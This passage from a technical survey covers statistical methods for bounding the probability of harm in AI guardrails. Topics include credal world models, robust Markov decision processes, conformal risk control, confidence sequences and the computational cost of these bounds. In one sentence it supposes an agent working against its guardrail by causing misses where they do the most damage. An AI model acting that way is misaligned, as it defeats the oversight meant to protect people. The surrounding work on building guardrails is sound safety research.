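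A calculation can lose the benefit of names if it ignores that an unknown is shared. In another IMP example, a shared unknown decides between red and green in one branch of a coin toss and between red and blue in the other. Green and blue are always equally likely, so if green scores 10, blue scores −10 and red scores 0, the expected score is exactly 0. IMP's quickest method calculates with intervals and does not track that the unknown is shared, so it gives a range from −5 to 5. The range is valid but wider than necessary, even though the model is correct.

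Sarkis and Zanasi (2025), in *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*, represent programs of this kind as diagrams of boxes and wires, with separate wires for the unknown choices. They give a complete set of rules for rewriting the diagrams, so whenever two diagrams describe the same table of distributions, the rules can prove it. Engineers who reorganise a model could use such a proof to show that its meaning has not changed.

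The 2024 construction covers only finitely many outcomes and excludes loops that could introduce an unlimited number of unknowns. It also draws each unknown only once, so repeated draws cannot be used to learn about it.

### Verification against a worst-case resolver

Many systems that an AI might control are modelled as Markov decision processes, where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. An interval Markov decision process gives a range for each transition probability, and a robust one can use any set of distributions over the next state. A resolver is a rule that settles everything the model leaves open. To verify a controller, a program calculates the highest probability of harm that any resolver could produce.

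The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. At each state, it takes the distribution over next states that gives the highest average harm probability for the remaining steps. One of Liell-Cock and Staton's examples is a robot that has two moves to get from point 0 to point 2, and each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Let harm mean that it fails to arrive. With one move left, the worst probability of failure is 0.4 from point 1 and 1 from point 0. At the start, if the first move succeeds with probability p, the worst probability of failure is

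0.4p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p,

which is highest at p = 0.6, where it equals 0.64.

This method assumes rectangularity, which means that the resolver can choose at each step without regard to earlier choices. If the robot's success rate is a fixed property of its motor, the calculation allows combinations of success rates that cannot occur. The bound remains valid, because a resolver that can choose freely at each step can also make the same choice every time. For the robot, the bound is also exact, because a success rate of 0.6 is the worst for both moves.

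### The cost of choosing afresh

Suppose a diverter in the chemical plant sends a share θ of a gas to one reactor and the rest to a second reactor an hour later. The probability of harm is 0.1θ in the first step and, if no harm has occurred, 0.1(1 − θ) in the second. The installers set θ to either 0.1 or 0.9, but nobody recorded which.

| θ in step one | θ in step two | Harm in step one | Harm in step two | Total probability of harm |
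|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.099 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.172 |

The totals are 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the probabilities of harm in the two steps. If the diverter cannot move, only the first two rows are possible, and the probability of harm is 0.099 in both. With rectangularity, the bound is 0.172, from the last row. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.10 would allow the process if it used the fixed-diverter probability and reject it if it used the rectangular bound. If someone could move the diverter between the steps, 0.172 would be the right figure.

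Rectangularity also prevents the reversal with Ellsberg's urn, where an agent plans to name black but switches to red after hearing that the ball is not yellow. However, it makes the bound on harm much looser. The probability that the ball is not yellow lies between 1/3 and 1, and so does the probability that it is red if it is not yellow. If the resolver can choose these two probabilities independently, the upper probability of harm for the plan to name black rises from 1/3 to 1, so the agent prefers red both before and after the announcement. But a probability of 1 would require all 90 balls to be red, and the urn is known to contain exactly 30 red balls.

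### When the looseness grows

Rectangularity doesn't loosen the bound on harm if one setting of the unknown is the worst for every part, as with the robot. It makes the bound much looser when different parts have different worst settings. Suppose a plant operates each of n valves once, exactly one valve is faulty, and operating the faulty one causes harm with probability 0.05.

| Number of valves | Bound if the faulty valve is fixed | Bound if the resolver chooses afresh |
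|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.098 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.64 |

There is a limit to this growth. Let F be the highest probability of harm over the whole run when the unknown stays fixed. No single step can have a worst-case probability of harm above F, so with n steps, the rectangular bound is at most

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ ≤ nF.

The same formula holds with the number of settings K in place of n. At each step, one of the K settings gives the lowest chance of avoiding harm. The product of these lowest chances over all steps is therefore at least the product of K chances, one for each setting, of avoiding harm throughout the run with that setting fixed. Each of these K chances is at least 1 − F.

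The looseness factor is therefore at most the smaller of the number of steps and the number of settings. The diverter has two settings, so the rectangular bound would be at most twice the fixed one, even over 1,000 steps. With the valves, each new part adds a setting, so the looseness can grow with the plant. The limit applies only when there is a single unknown that stays fixed and has finitely many settings.

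Replacing rectangularity with a fixed unknown can also produce an invalid bound. Suppose two valves open independently with the same unknown probability p between 0.1 and 0.9, and harm occurs if exactly one opens. The probability of harm is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.18 at both ends of the range but 0.50 at p = 0.5. A program that checked only the two ends would report an invalid bound of 0.18. A named choice between 0.1 and 0.9 that applies to both valves gives the same invalid bound, because it only mixes runs where both valves use 0.1 with runs where both use 0.9. The rectangular bound of 0.82 is valid but loose.

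### Certificates for every model in the class

One kind of proof certificate assigns each state of the system a nonnegative number, which is 1 at harmful states. Under every distribution in the credal set, the expected number at the next state is at most the number at the current state. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching harm is then at most the number at the starting state. Bengio and colleagues apply the same inequality to posterior weights, but here it covers a whole class of models. ARIA has funded a project by Mirco Giacobbe on this family of certificates.

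For the diverter, a certificate can assign 0.172 to the start, 0.09 to the state after step one and 0 to a safe finish. With θ = 0.9, the expected value after step one is 0.09 × 1 + 0.91 × 0.09, or about 0.172, which matches the value at the start. With θ = 0.1, it is 0.099, which is lower. Mixtures of the two settings give averages of these values, so the checker only has to examine θ = 0.9 and θ = 0.1.

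No certificate that uses a single number for the state after step one can prove a better bound, because that number must be at least 0.09 to cover θ = 0.1 in step two. To prove 0.099, the modeller can make θ part of the state. The state after step one then gets 0.09 if θ is 0.1 and 0.01 if θ is 0.9, and both starting states get 0.099. This requires a separate copy of every state for each setting of the unknown, and each added unknown multiplies the number of copies.

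A certificate that covers a credal set also covers every subset of it. Engineers can therefore replace one part of a model with a more detailed version without a new proof, if they show that the new part's distributions lie within the old part's set. In its theory call, ARIA asks for a language that can state and verify such relationships. If an inspection shows that the diverter can also be set to θ = 1, the old set does not contain every possibility. The fixed-diverter bound rises to 0.10 and the rectangular bound to 0.181, so both certificates fail and engineers need new ones.

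## Bounds justified by how often they hold

A harm bound from a posterior needs a prior that gives the truth some weight, and one from a credal world model needs a set wide enough to contain the truth. A bound can also rest on coverage, which is how often a procedure's set contains the truth, or its bound holds, over repeated datasets. An engineer can use a procedure that fails on at most 5 per cent of datasets without deciding how plausible any theory is, but must know how the data relate to the case at hand.

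### Harmless trials

Suppose operators open the valve n times under unchanged conditions, the outcomes are independent, and no harm follows. If each opening causes harm with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any larger p would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time, so 3/n is a 95 per cent upper bound on the probability of harm. With 3,000 harmless trials, the bound is 0.1 per cent.

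The 95 per cent describes how often the procedure gives a bound that holds. If the true probability of harm is above 0.1 per cent, at most 5 per cent of test series of this length will be clean and so give a bound that is too low. The calculation doesn't give a 95 per cent probability that this particular valve is safe enough, because that would require a prior.

### Conformal prediction and conformal risk control

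Conformal prediction turns the past errors of any predictor into a margin for the next prediction. Suppose a model predicts the peak pressure after each opening of the valve. Engineers take K past openings that they did not use to build the model and record how far the real pressure exceeded the prediction each time. In the form that Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, use for collision avoidance, the margin q is the k-th smallest of these errors, where

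k = (K + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up,

and the guarantee is that the next error is at most q with probability at least 1 − ε. With K = 99 and ε = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest error. If k is larger than K, the margin is infinite.

The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the cases would have the same joint distribution in any order. The next error is then equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 errors, so it is among the k smallest with probability at least k/(K + 1). This holds even if the model is poor, but the margin will then be large.

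*Conformal risk control* generalises this from missed predictions to other losses. A setting λ controls how cautious the system is, and the loss Lᵢ(λ) in past case i lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as λ increases. In the method of *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), the engineers choose the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss in the next case is then at most α if the cases are exchangeable and the most cautious setting always keeps the loss within α. The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss in the next case.

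For a guardrail, the loss can be 1 if it allows a harmful action and 0 otherwise. A stricter guardrail allows fewer actions, so its loss is never higher, and a guardrail that rejects everything has zero loss. If no harmful action gets through in n labelled cases, the condition becomes 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, so 999 cases are enough for α = 0.001. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows that the standard method leaves part of its permitted risk unused and can be tightened. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the guarantee from the average loss to the average over the worst cases. The extended guarantee suits rare, severe harms better but still requires exchangeable data.

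### What the average leaves out

Conformal risk control needs 999 harmless cases to bound the risk at 0.1 per cent, while the earlier rule needs 3,000, because the conformal guarantee averages over all test series. Suppose a guardrail lets the valve open only after 999 harmless trials, and the true probability of harm is 0.2 per cent. The valve passes this test 13.5 per cent of the time, and every later opening then carries twice the stated risk. The conformal guarantee still holds, because the other 86.5 per cent of test series end in a veto and bring the average risk below 0.1 per cent.

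An operator with only one dataset may prefer a guarantee for that dataset. Binny and Dixit give a formula for guarantees that hold with a chosen probability over the draw of the calibration data. For 999 cases with ε = 0.001 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives coverage of 99.7 per cent. The remaining 0.3 per cent is about 3/n, where n is the number of cases.

The average also covers all proposals, including those the guardrail rejects. If a guardrail allows an opening only when the predicted pressure plus the margin is below the tank's limit, at most 5 per cent of all proposals are allowed and lead to a pressure above the limit. If it allows only one proposal in ten, up to half of the openings it allows could push the pressure above the limit.

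Coverage can also be good on average but poor in a particular context. The action in the earlier example causes harm in about 1.4 per cent of all cases but in 40 per cent of those from a rare context. With 10,000 labelled cases, conformal risk control with α = 0.02 lets the guardrail allow the action everywhere, including in the rare context. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) point out in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* that no method can guarantee coverage at every possible input from a finite sample. Engineers who recognise the rare context can calibrate separately for it, but they need at least 1/α − 1 cases from each such context, which is 49 for α = 0.02.

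### Confidence sequences

The guarantees so far hold only if the operators look at the data once, after a number of trials fixed in advance. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of harm is below 1 per cent, they need 299 harmless trials. If one of the first 299 trials causes harm, they might continue to trial 473, because one harm in 473 trials gives the same bound. If the true probability is exactly 1 per cent, the chance of passing at one of these two points is about 7.6 per cent instead of 5. With unlimited further looks, the valve would be certain to pass eventually.

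A confidence sequence removes this problem. It is a series of sets, one after each observation, and the probability that every set contains the true value is at least 1 − δ. To build one, the engineers keep a running score for each candidate value. The score starts at 1, is never negative, and does not rise in expectation if that candidate is the true value. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the true value's score ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The set therefore consists of all candidates whose score is still below 1/δ.

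One such score for a harm probability p is the average probability of the data over all values of p, weighted by a prior, divided by their probability under p itself. With a uniform prior, n harmless trials give the score

1 ÷ ((n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ).

At δ = 0.05, every p with a score below 20 stays in the set. After 3,000 harmless trials, the highest p in the set is about 0.37 per cent. The bound for a single look is 0.1 per cent, so allowing the engineers to stop at any time makes the bound 3.7 times looser here. The guarantee holds even if the prior is inaccurate, but *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) requires the engineers to choose the prior independently of the data.

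Continuous monitoring widens the interval by a factor that grows slowly with the number of observations t. According to *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the best possible width is proportional to √((log log t + log(1/δ))/t), compared with √(log(1/δ)/t) for a fixed-time interval.

### The posterior bound as a coverage statement

The same construction works for a list of theories. For each theory, let the score be its prior weight divided by its current posterior weight. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) proves that this ratio starts at 1 and stays constant in expectation for the true value of a parameter. This is the supermartingale argument that Bengio and colleagues use for the inverse weight of the true theory. It follows that the set of all theories with

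posterior weight ≥ δ × the theory's own prior weight

contains the truth at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

| Theory | Prior weight | Posterior weight | Posterior ÷ prior | In the set at δ = 0.10 | In the set at δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (gauge works) | 1/3 | 0.90 | 2.70 | Yes | Yes |
| B (gauge reads low) | 1/3 | 0.08 | 0.24 | Yes | Yes |
| C (gauge has stuck) | 1/3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | No | Yes |

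The highest harm probability in the ratio set is 0.05 at δ = 0.10 and 0.60 at δ = 0.05. The plausible set gave the same bounds, but the designer no longer has to know the prior weight of the true theory. With a fixed cutoff of α = 0.001, the plausible set had no guarantee of containing a true theory whose prior weight was 0.001 or less. At δ = 0.10, the ratio set contains the true theory with probability at least 0.90, whichever theory on the list is true.

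This protection makes the ratio set larger. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic twins match the true model until some unprecedented event. Until then, they have the same ratio as the true model, so they stay in the set as long as the true model does. The plausible set can exclude a twin because its prior weight is tiny, but the ratio set cannot exclude it for that reason, which makes overcaution harder to avoid.

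The prior still affects how tight the bound is, but not whether it is valid. If the designer had given theory C a prior weight of 0.80 and the others 0.10 each, the same readings would give the three theories ratios of 7.9, 0.70 and 0.18. All three would then stay in the set at δ = 0.10, and the bound would be 0.60. The guarantee covers only a prior chosen in advance, so it does not hold if the designer tries several priors and keeps the one that gives the lowest bound.

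According to *Universal Inference* (2019), the intersection of all the sets so far is also a confidence sequence. A theory that has dropped out can therefore stay out, and if the harm probability under each theory is fixed, the bound never rises.

A bound on how often the true theory is covered does not by itself limit how often harm occurs, because the guardrail may allow anything if the true theory has dropped out. The probability that the guardrail allows a given action and harm follows is therefore at most δ plus its threshold, or 0.20 if both are 0.10. The guarantee still requires realizability.

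### False confidence

Unlike the ratio set, a posterior probability can indicate safety almost regardless of the facts. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) identifies this problem in forecasts of satellite collisions. Navigators estimate how far apart two satellites will be when they pass, express the error in that estimate as a normal distribution, and compute the probability that the distance is less than the satellites' combined size.

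Let R be the combined size and S the standard deviation of the estimate in each direction. The computed probability is highest when the best estimate is a direct hit, and it then equals

1 − exp(−R²/(2S²)).

If S is ten times R, this is 0.5 per cent, so the navigator will always be at least 99.5 per cent confident that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. Noisier tracking data raise this confidence further, because the normal distribution spreads out and puts less probability on the small region where the satellites touch. Balch and colleagues report that the uncertainty usually exceeds ten times the combined size.

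A lower alarm threshold helps only when the data are good. A NASA group treats an encounter as high-risk when the computed probability of collision exceeds 0.044 per cent. Balch and colleagues calculated how often this rule would flag an impending head-on collision.

| S ÷ R | Highest computed collision probability | Chance of flagging a head-on collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 per cent | 91.2 per cent |
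| 20 | 0.12 per cent | 64.8 per cent |
| Above 33.74 | Below 0.044 per cent | 0 |

For two satellites with a combined radius of 5 metres, the rule cannot flag any collision until the uncertainty is below about 170 metres.

The false confidence theorem generalises the problem to any posterior with a bounded probability density. For any true value and any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a false claim that, with probability at least p over the data, gets a posterior probability of at least 1 − α. The proof uses a height η that the density stays below with probability at least p. When the density stays below η, a region of volume α/η around the true value has a posterior probability of at most η × α/η = α, so the false claim that the value lies outside the region has a probability of at least 1 − α. This holds for any amount of data, although more data make the region smaller.

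The false claim is often of no interest. If an estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, a Bayesian with a flat prior will always be at least 99 per cent sure of the false claim that the true value lies outside the interval extending 0.0125 either side of it. This matters only if harm occurs in such a small region, as it does in satellite collisions. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts must check case by case whether the affected claims are important.

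As with the valve, a Bayesian can reply that the computed probability is correct as a long-run rate. If true distances are spread as evenly as the calculation assumes, one in 200 encounters with an estimated direct hit and an S of 10R will end in a collision. But a guardrail that must catch most impending disasters cannot rely on this probability, because it will also be low for the encounters that end in a collision.

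Balch and colleagues' solution is a validity criterion from earlier work by Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu. For every α and every false claim, the probability of assigning that claim a belief of 1 − α or more must be at most α. An ordinary posterior violates this because any belief it withholds from "collision" goes to "no collision", whereas valid inference must be able to withhold belief from both.

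A confidence region that contains the truth with probability 1 − α meets the criterion. Its user assigns belief 1 − α to every claim that is true throughout the region and belief 0 to every other claim. A false claim can receive belief 1 − α only if the region misses the truth, which happens with probability at most α. These beliefs are the lower probabilities of the credal set of all distributions that give the region a probability of at least 1 − α. They are imprecise because they are required to be reliable, and the argument doesn't depend on how a rational person should represent ignorance.

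Balch and colleagues draw an ellipsoid of four standard deviations around each satellite's estimated position. The ellipsoid contains the true position about 99.9 per cent of the time. If the operator moves a satellite whenever two ellipsoids overlap, the collision rate over many encounters is at most 0.227 per cent, provided the errors are normal and unbiased. With noisy data, the ellipsoids are large and overlap often, so the operator has to make many unnecessary manoeuvres or collect better data.

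### Coverage after conditions change

Conformal guarantees no longer hold when new cases stop resembling the calibration data. Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with a target of intervals that contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. When test and training cases came from the same conditions, the conformal methods' coverage was at least 94.6 per cent on every dataset. They then tested the methods under conditions that were rare or absent in the training data, such as concrete older than any specimen used for training. For the 11 methods that always give an interval, mean coverage fell to between 40 and 75 per cent.

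The twelfth method gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one, and returns an infinite interval when too few do. It stayed near its target on the cases where it returned a finite interval, but under the severe shift it returned an infinite one for 85 per cent of cases. A guardrail would treat an infinite interval as a veto, which is the right response to having too little relevant data. The method can still fail without warning when the inputs look familiar but their relation to the outcome has changed.

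The size of the loss in coverage is hard to predict. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, calibrated models to 90 per cent coverage for eight supply-chain tasks in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and tested them on later data. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard tests for a change in the data flagged all eight tasks, so they could not separate harmless changes from harmful ones. Models that relied heavily on a single input tended to lose the most coverage, but there were exceptions.

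In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), five models for detecting kidney disease covered only 21 to 25 per cent of cases from another dataset, against a target of 90 per cent. A change in the data can also raise coverage. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), coverage rose from 90 to 94.6 per cent because the new cases were concentrated where outcomes varied less. A monitor that only detects changes in the data will therefore raise some false alarms.

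### When the agent changes the data

When an agent adapts to its guardrail, its actions change the data. Binny and Dixit study a robot that moves among other agents and calibrates its safety margin on their past behaviour. Once the robot keeps a larger distance, the others move differently, and the calibration data are out of date. Binny and Dixit therefore recalibrate after every change until the margin stops changing. They prove that it will settle if each adjustment is smaller than the last by a fixed factor. In simulations with two or three agents, success rates improved by up to 9.6 per cent over other conformal methods.

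Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* that this guarantee applies to the settled state but not to the rounds before it. Their method covers every round. Before a car changes its driving policy, they calculate how far the change could shift a pedestrian's path and add that distance to the calibrated margin. The method requires a starting margin that is already safe and a limit on how strongly pedestrians react to the car. That limit is an assumption about a set of possible behaviours, so part of the guarantee again rests on a credal model.

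Other methods adjust the margin continually and guarantee only the long-run average rate of misses. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes this about one such method, AdaptNC. Like low regret, a low average miss rate does not protect any particular decision, and an agent working against the guardrail would try to cause misses where they do the most damage.

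*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how much the agent's behaviour can change. It starts from a policy known to be safe enough and caps how much more probable the new policy can make any action. If no action becomes more than ten times as probable, and the agent meets the same situations as before, harm can be at most ten times as frequent. An action that the safe policy never takes remains forbidden. Data from the safe policy determine how high the cap can be, but more data are needed when a new case can count up to ten times as much as before. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, about 10,000 harmless cases are then needed instead of 999.

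In a simulated task of designing biomolecular sequences, more than 80 per cent of the uncontrolled agent's proposals were soon infeasible, while the method kept this share near the chosen limit. The method also improved the designs, but only at limits above 60 per cent, which is far too high for a safety guardrail. The guarantee holds only on average over situations, and it requires the agent's action probabilities, which an outside guardrail may not have.

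### Catastrophes without examples

All these methods learn from cases labelled as harmful or harmless, and for a catastrophe there may be no safe way to collect them. Four harmless openings of the valve would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, the 0.60 probability of harm that applies if the gauge is stuck. But if the gauge is stuck, four openings will cause harm with probability 97 per cent. In general, a test long enough to detect a danger with 95 per cent confidence detects it by causing the harm. To show at the same confidence that an action causes catastrophe less than once in a million times, operators would need about three million harmless trials under the conditions in which they intend to use it. Bengio and colleagues leave to future work the question of where data about harm would come from.

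Engineers can count near misses instead. If 3,000 openings produce no pressure alarm, the probability of an alarm at each opening is at most 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If at most one alarm in 100 leads to an explosion, and no explosion happens without an alarm, the probability of an explosion at each opening is at most one in 100,000. The trials support the 0.1 per cent figure, but the one-in-100 figure has to come from a theory of how alarms lead to explosions, and a different theory could make it 100 times larger.

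Engineers can generate as many labelled explosions as they want in a simulator, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulator. If the simulator's probability for any event differs from the real one by at most 0.01, the bound on real harm is the simulated bound plus 0.01, so even unlimited simulated runs cannot support a bound below 1 per cent. To reach one in a million, the engineers would need a simulator whose error on explosions is smaller than that, and they would have to establish this without observing real explosions.

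## The cost of computing each kind of bound

With three theories about the pressure gauge, a guardrail can compute the posterior average and the worst case in a few multiplications. Realistic world models are much larger. If each theory specifies the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about a plant, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible theories, far too many to examine one by one. Even under a single theory, the probability of harm can be hard to compute.

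### Bayesian and credal networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of a system's variables, such as the state of each pump and the pressure in each tank. Arrows point to each variable from the variables that directly influence it, and a table gives its probabilities for each combination of those variables' values. A credal network has the same kind of diagram, with a credal set in place of each distribution in the tables. Inference means finding the probability of an event, such as harm, given some observations. In a credal network, the result is a lower and an upper probability.

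According to Cozman and Mauá's *On the Complexity of Propositional and Relational Credal Networks*, exact inference is PP-complete in Bayesian networks and NPᴾᴾ-complete in credal networks. PP contains problems that amount to asking whether more than half of a very large number of cases have some property. NPᴾᴾ contains problems for which a program with access to a PP solver can quickly check a proposed solution. The complete problems are the hardest in each class, and no known algorithm for them avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

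A guardrail can justify a veto by finding one distribution in each credal set such that the resulting Bayesian network gives a probability of harm above 0.10. Proving that the upper probability is at most 0.10, so that the action can be allowed, requires ruling out every combination of distributions, and no comparably short proof is known.

### Where the extra cost comes from

Suppose two independent pumps each run with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7, and harm occurs if both run or both stop. If the probabilities are p and q, the probability of harm is

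pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The maximum lies at a corner, where each probability is at one end of its range. It is 0.58, when both are 0.7. The other corners give 0.52 when both are 0.4, and 0.46 when one is 0.4 and the other is 0.7. A program that starts with both at 0.4 and changes one at a time finds no improvement, so it stops and reports 0.52, which is too low to be a valid upper bound.

If 30 probabilities are each known only to lie within a range, there are more than a billion corners, or combinations of endpoints. If the probability of harm were linear in those probabilities, linear programming could find its maximum without checking every corner. *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2014) describes a credal set for one variable that is defined by 20 simple limits but has about a million extreme distributions, and linear programming handles it easily.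 The extra computation is needed when probabilities from different sets are multiplied together, which makes the optimisation non-linear. *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) also attributes the difficulty to this non-linearity.

The calculation for the pumps assumes strong independence, which means the pumps are independent under every extreme distribution in the set. Epistemic irrelevance is a weaker assumption, under which learning the state of one pump may change the probability for the other within its range, but not the range itself. For example, if each pump runs with probability 0.7 when the other is running and 0.4 when the other is stopped, the upper probability of harm rises from 0.58 to 0.66. The upper bound under epistemic irrelevance is never lower than the one under strong independence.

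The table lists the results for exact inference that Mauá and colleagues prove or collect, with Cozman and Mauá's classes in the last row. A polytree has at most one path between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A tree is a polytree in which each variable has at most one incoming arrow.

| Network and question | Bayesian network | Credal network, strong independence | Credal network, epistemic irrelevance |
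|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state observed through sensors, question about the latest state | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Tree, no observations | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Tree, with observations | Polynomial | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Polytree, yes-or-no variables | Polynomial | Polynomial | Unknown |
| Polytree, variables with three values | Polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
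| Any network | PP-complete | NPᴾᴾ-complete | NPᴾᴾ-hard |

To show that computing the upper probability is hard on trees, Mauá and colleagues build a tree from the puzzle of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number becomes a variable with a credal set, and choosing one of two extreme distributions for that variable puts the number in one group or the other. If the numbers are scaled to add up to 2 and the first group sums to a, the upper probability comes from the choices that make 2⁻ᵃ + 2⁻⁽²⁻ᵃ⁾ as small as possible. This expression is smallest at a = 1, where the two sums are equal. A fast way to compute the upper probability would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that for every list.

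Epistemic irrelevance makes trees easier because a program can choose the worst distribution for one variable at a time, separately for each situation. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) notes that for about ten years the only general method was a linear programme that worked for very small networks, and that the later efficient algorithms all apply to trees.

Approximation is also hard. According to Mauá and colleagues, *The Inferential Complexity of Bayesian and Credal Networks* (de Campos and Cozman, 2005) showed that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a limit on its error under strong independence, even for polytrees. A later method can efficiently reach any chosen precision if each variable has few possible values and the diagram is close to a tree.

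### Robust Markov decision processes

Rectangularity, which lets the worst case be chosen separately at each step, also reduces the computation needed for harm bounds. For a fixed controller and a run of fixed length, the upper probability of harm can be calculated backward from the final step by solving one small linear programme per state and step. With 100 states and 1,000 steps, that is 100,000 small linear programmes.

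Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studies the total payoff over runs with no fixed end, where a payoff t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If linear inequalities define the rectangular set, evaluating a fixed controller takes polynomial time. Finding the best controller also takes polynomial time if γ is fixed. If γ is part of the input, a polynomial-time algorithm would settle a long-standing open question about parity games, a kind of two-player game on graphs.

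A fixed discount factor γ is a restriction for safety. At γ = 0.9, an explosion 50 steps ahead counts only 0.5 per cent as much as one now, so a designer would want γ close to 1. But for an ordinary Markov decision process with 100 states, the known upper limit on the number of iterations is about 140 times higher at γ = 0.999 than at γ = 0.9. A guardrail that only has to verify a given controller avoids this problem.

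Other results from 2026 are strongly polynomial, meaning the number of arithmetic operations depends on the size of the model, not on how many digits its probabilities have. They all assume a fixed γ.

- Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, prove this for sets that let each transition probability deviate from an estimate by up to a fixed amount.
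- Asadi (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets*, adds sets that limit the sum of the deviations, and proves hardness results for other distances in the same family, whose sets have curved boundaries.
- Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, extend the result to general intervals and to Wasserstein sets, which limit how far probability can move between outcomes.

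These computations take time polynomial in the number of states, which can be huge. A plant with 30 devices that are each on or off has more than a billion states. A modeller who gives up rectangularity to get a tighter bound also has many more models to solve. If 20 unknowns each have two possible settings that stay fixed throughout the run, that means about a million ordinary models.

### How amortised inference works

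A Bayesian has to find the posterior over theories before using it. The weight of one theory, its prior times the probability of the data under it, is often easy to compute. The constant Z in Bayes' rule is difficult to compute because it is the sum of these weights over all theories. Amortised inference, for example with a GFlowNet, trains a neural network to sample theories in proportion to their weights without computing that sum.

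1. The network builds a theory step by step, for example by answering one question about the plant at a time. At each step it gives a probability for every possible answer and draws one.
2. A program multiplies the probabilities of the chosen answers. The product q is the probability that the network builds this theory.
3. The program computes the theory's weight w, the prior times the probability of the data. This involves no other theory.
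4. The program compares q with w/Z, using an estimate of Z that it learns during training. A common loss is (ln(Zq/w))², which is zero when the two agree.
5. The program adjusts the network and the estimate of Z to reduce the loss, then repeats the process with new theories.

If the loss is zero for every theory, then q = w/Z for all of them. Since the probabilities q add up to 1, Z must be the sum of w over all theories, so q is the exact posterior.

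Training the network takes a lot of computation, but each later use takes little. To draw a theory that answers 100 yes-or-no questions, the network makes 100 choices instead of comparing 10³⁰ theories. A guardrail can then average the harm probabilities of the theories drawn. For the valve, 1,000 draws estimate the posterior predictive probability of harm, 0.0169, with a standard error of about 0.003. When new data arrive, the network needs further training unless it can take them as input and generalise correctly.

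Bengio and colleagues consider amortised inference plausible for Scientist AI because researchers have already used it to infer causal structures and to sample from difficult posteriors in language models. Those results show that the method can work, but not that its errors are small enough for a guardrail.

### Searching for the cautious theory

The plausible set contains the theories with enough posterior weight to count. A guardrail that takes the worst case over this set needs more than samples from the posterior. Bengio and colleagues write that approximating the set, whether by amortisation or by random sampling, is "much more difficult than approximating the posterior alone".

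A rare theory can determine a maximum while barely affecting an average. With 1,000 equally likely theories and δ = 0.10, the cutoff α had to be below 0.0001. The plausible set then includes a theory with a posterior weight of 0.0001. If that theory predicts certain harm, the bound is 1, even though the theory adds only 0.0001 to the posterior predictive. A guardrail needs about 30,000 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of drawing the theory at least once. The guardrail also cannot determine from one theory alone whether that theory is in the set, because membership depends on the combined weight of all higher-ranked theories.

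Bengio and colleagues propose searching for a cautious theory by sampling at a low temperature. The sampler gives each theory a score and draws theories in proportion to

score^(1/T),

where T is the temperature. As T falls, the draws concentrate on the highest score. In the guardrail for independent observations, the score is the posterior weight times the harm probability, which is 0.0009, 0.0040 and 0.0120 for the three theories about the gauge. At T = 1, the sampler draws the stuck-gauge theory 71 per cent of the time. This rises to 90 per cent at T = 0.5 and to 99.6 per cent at T = 0.2.

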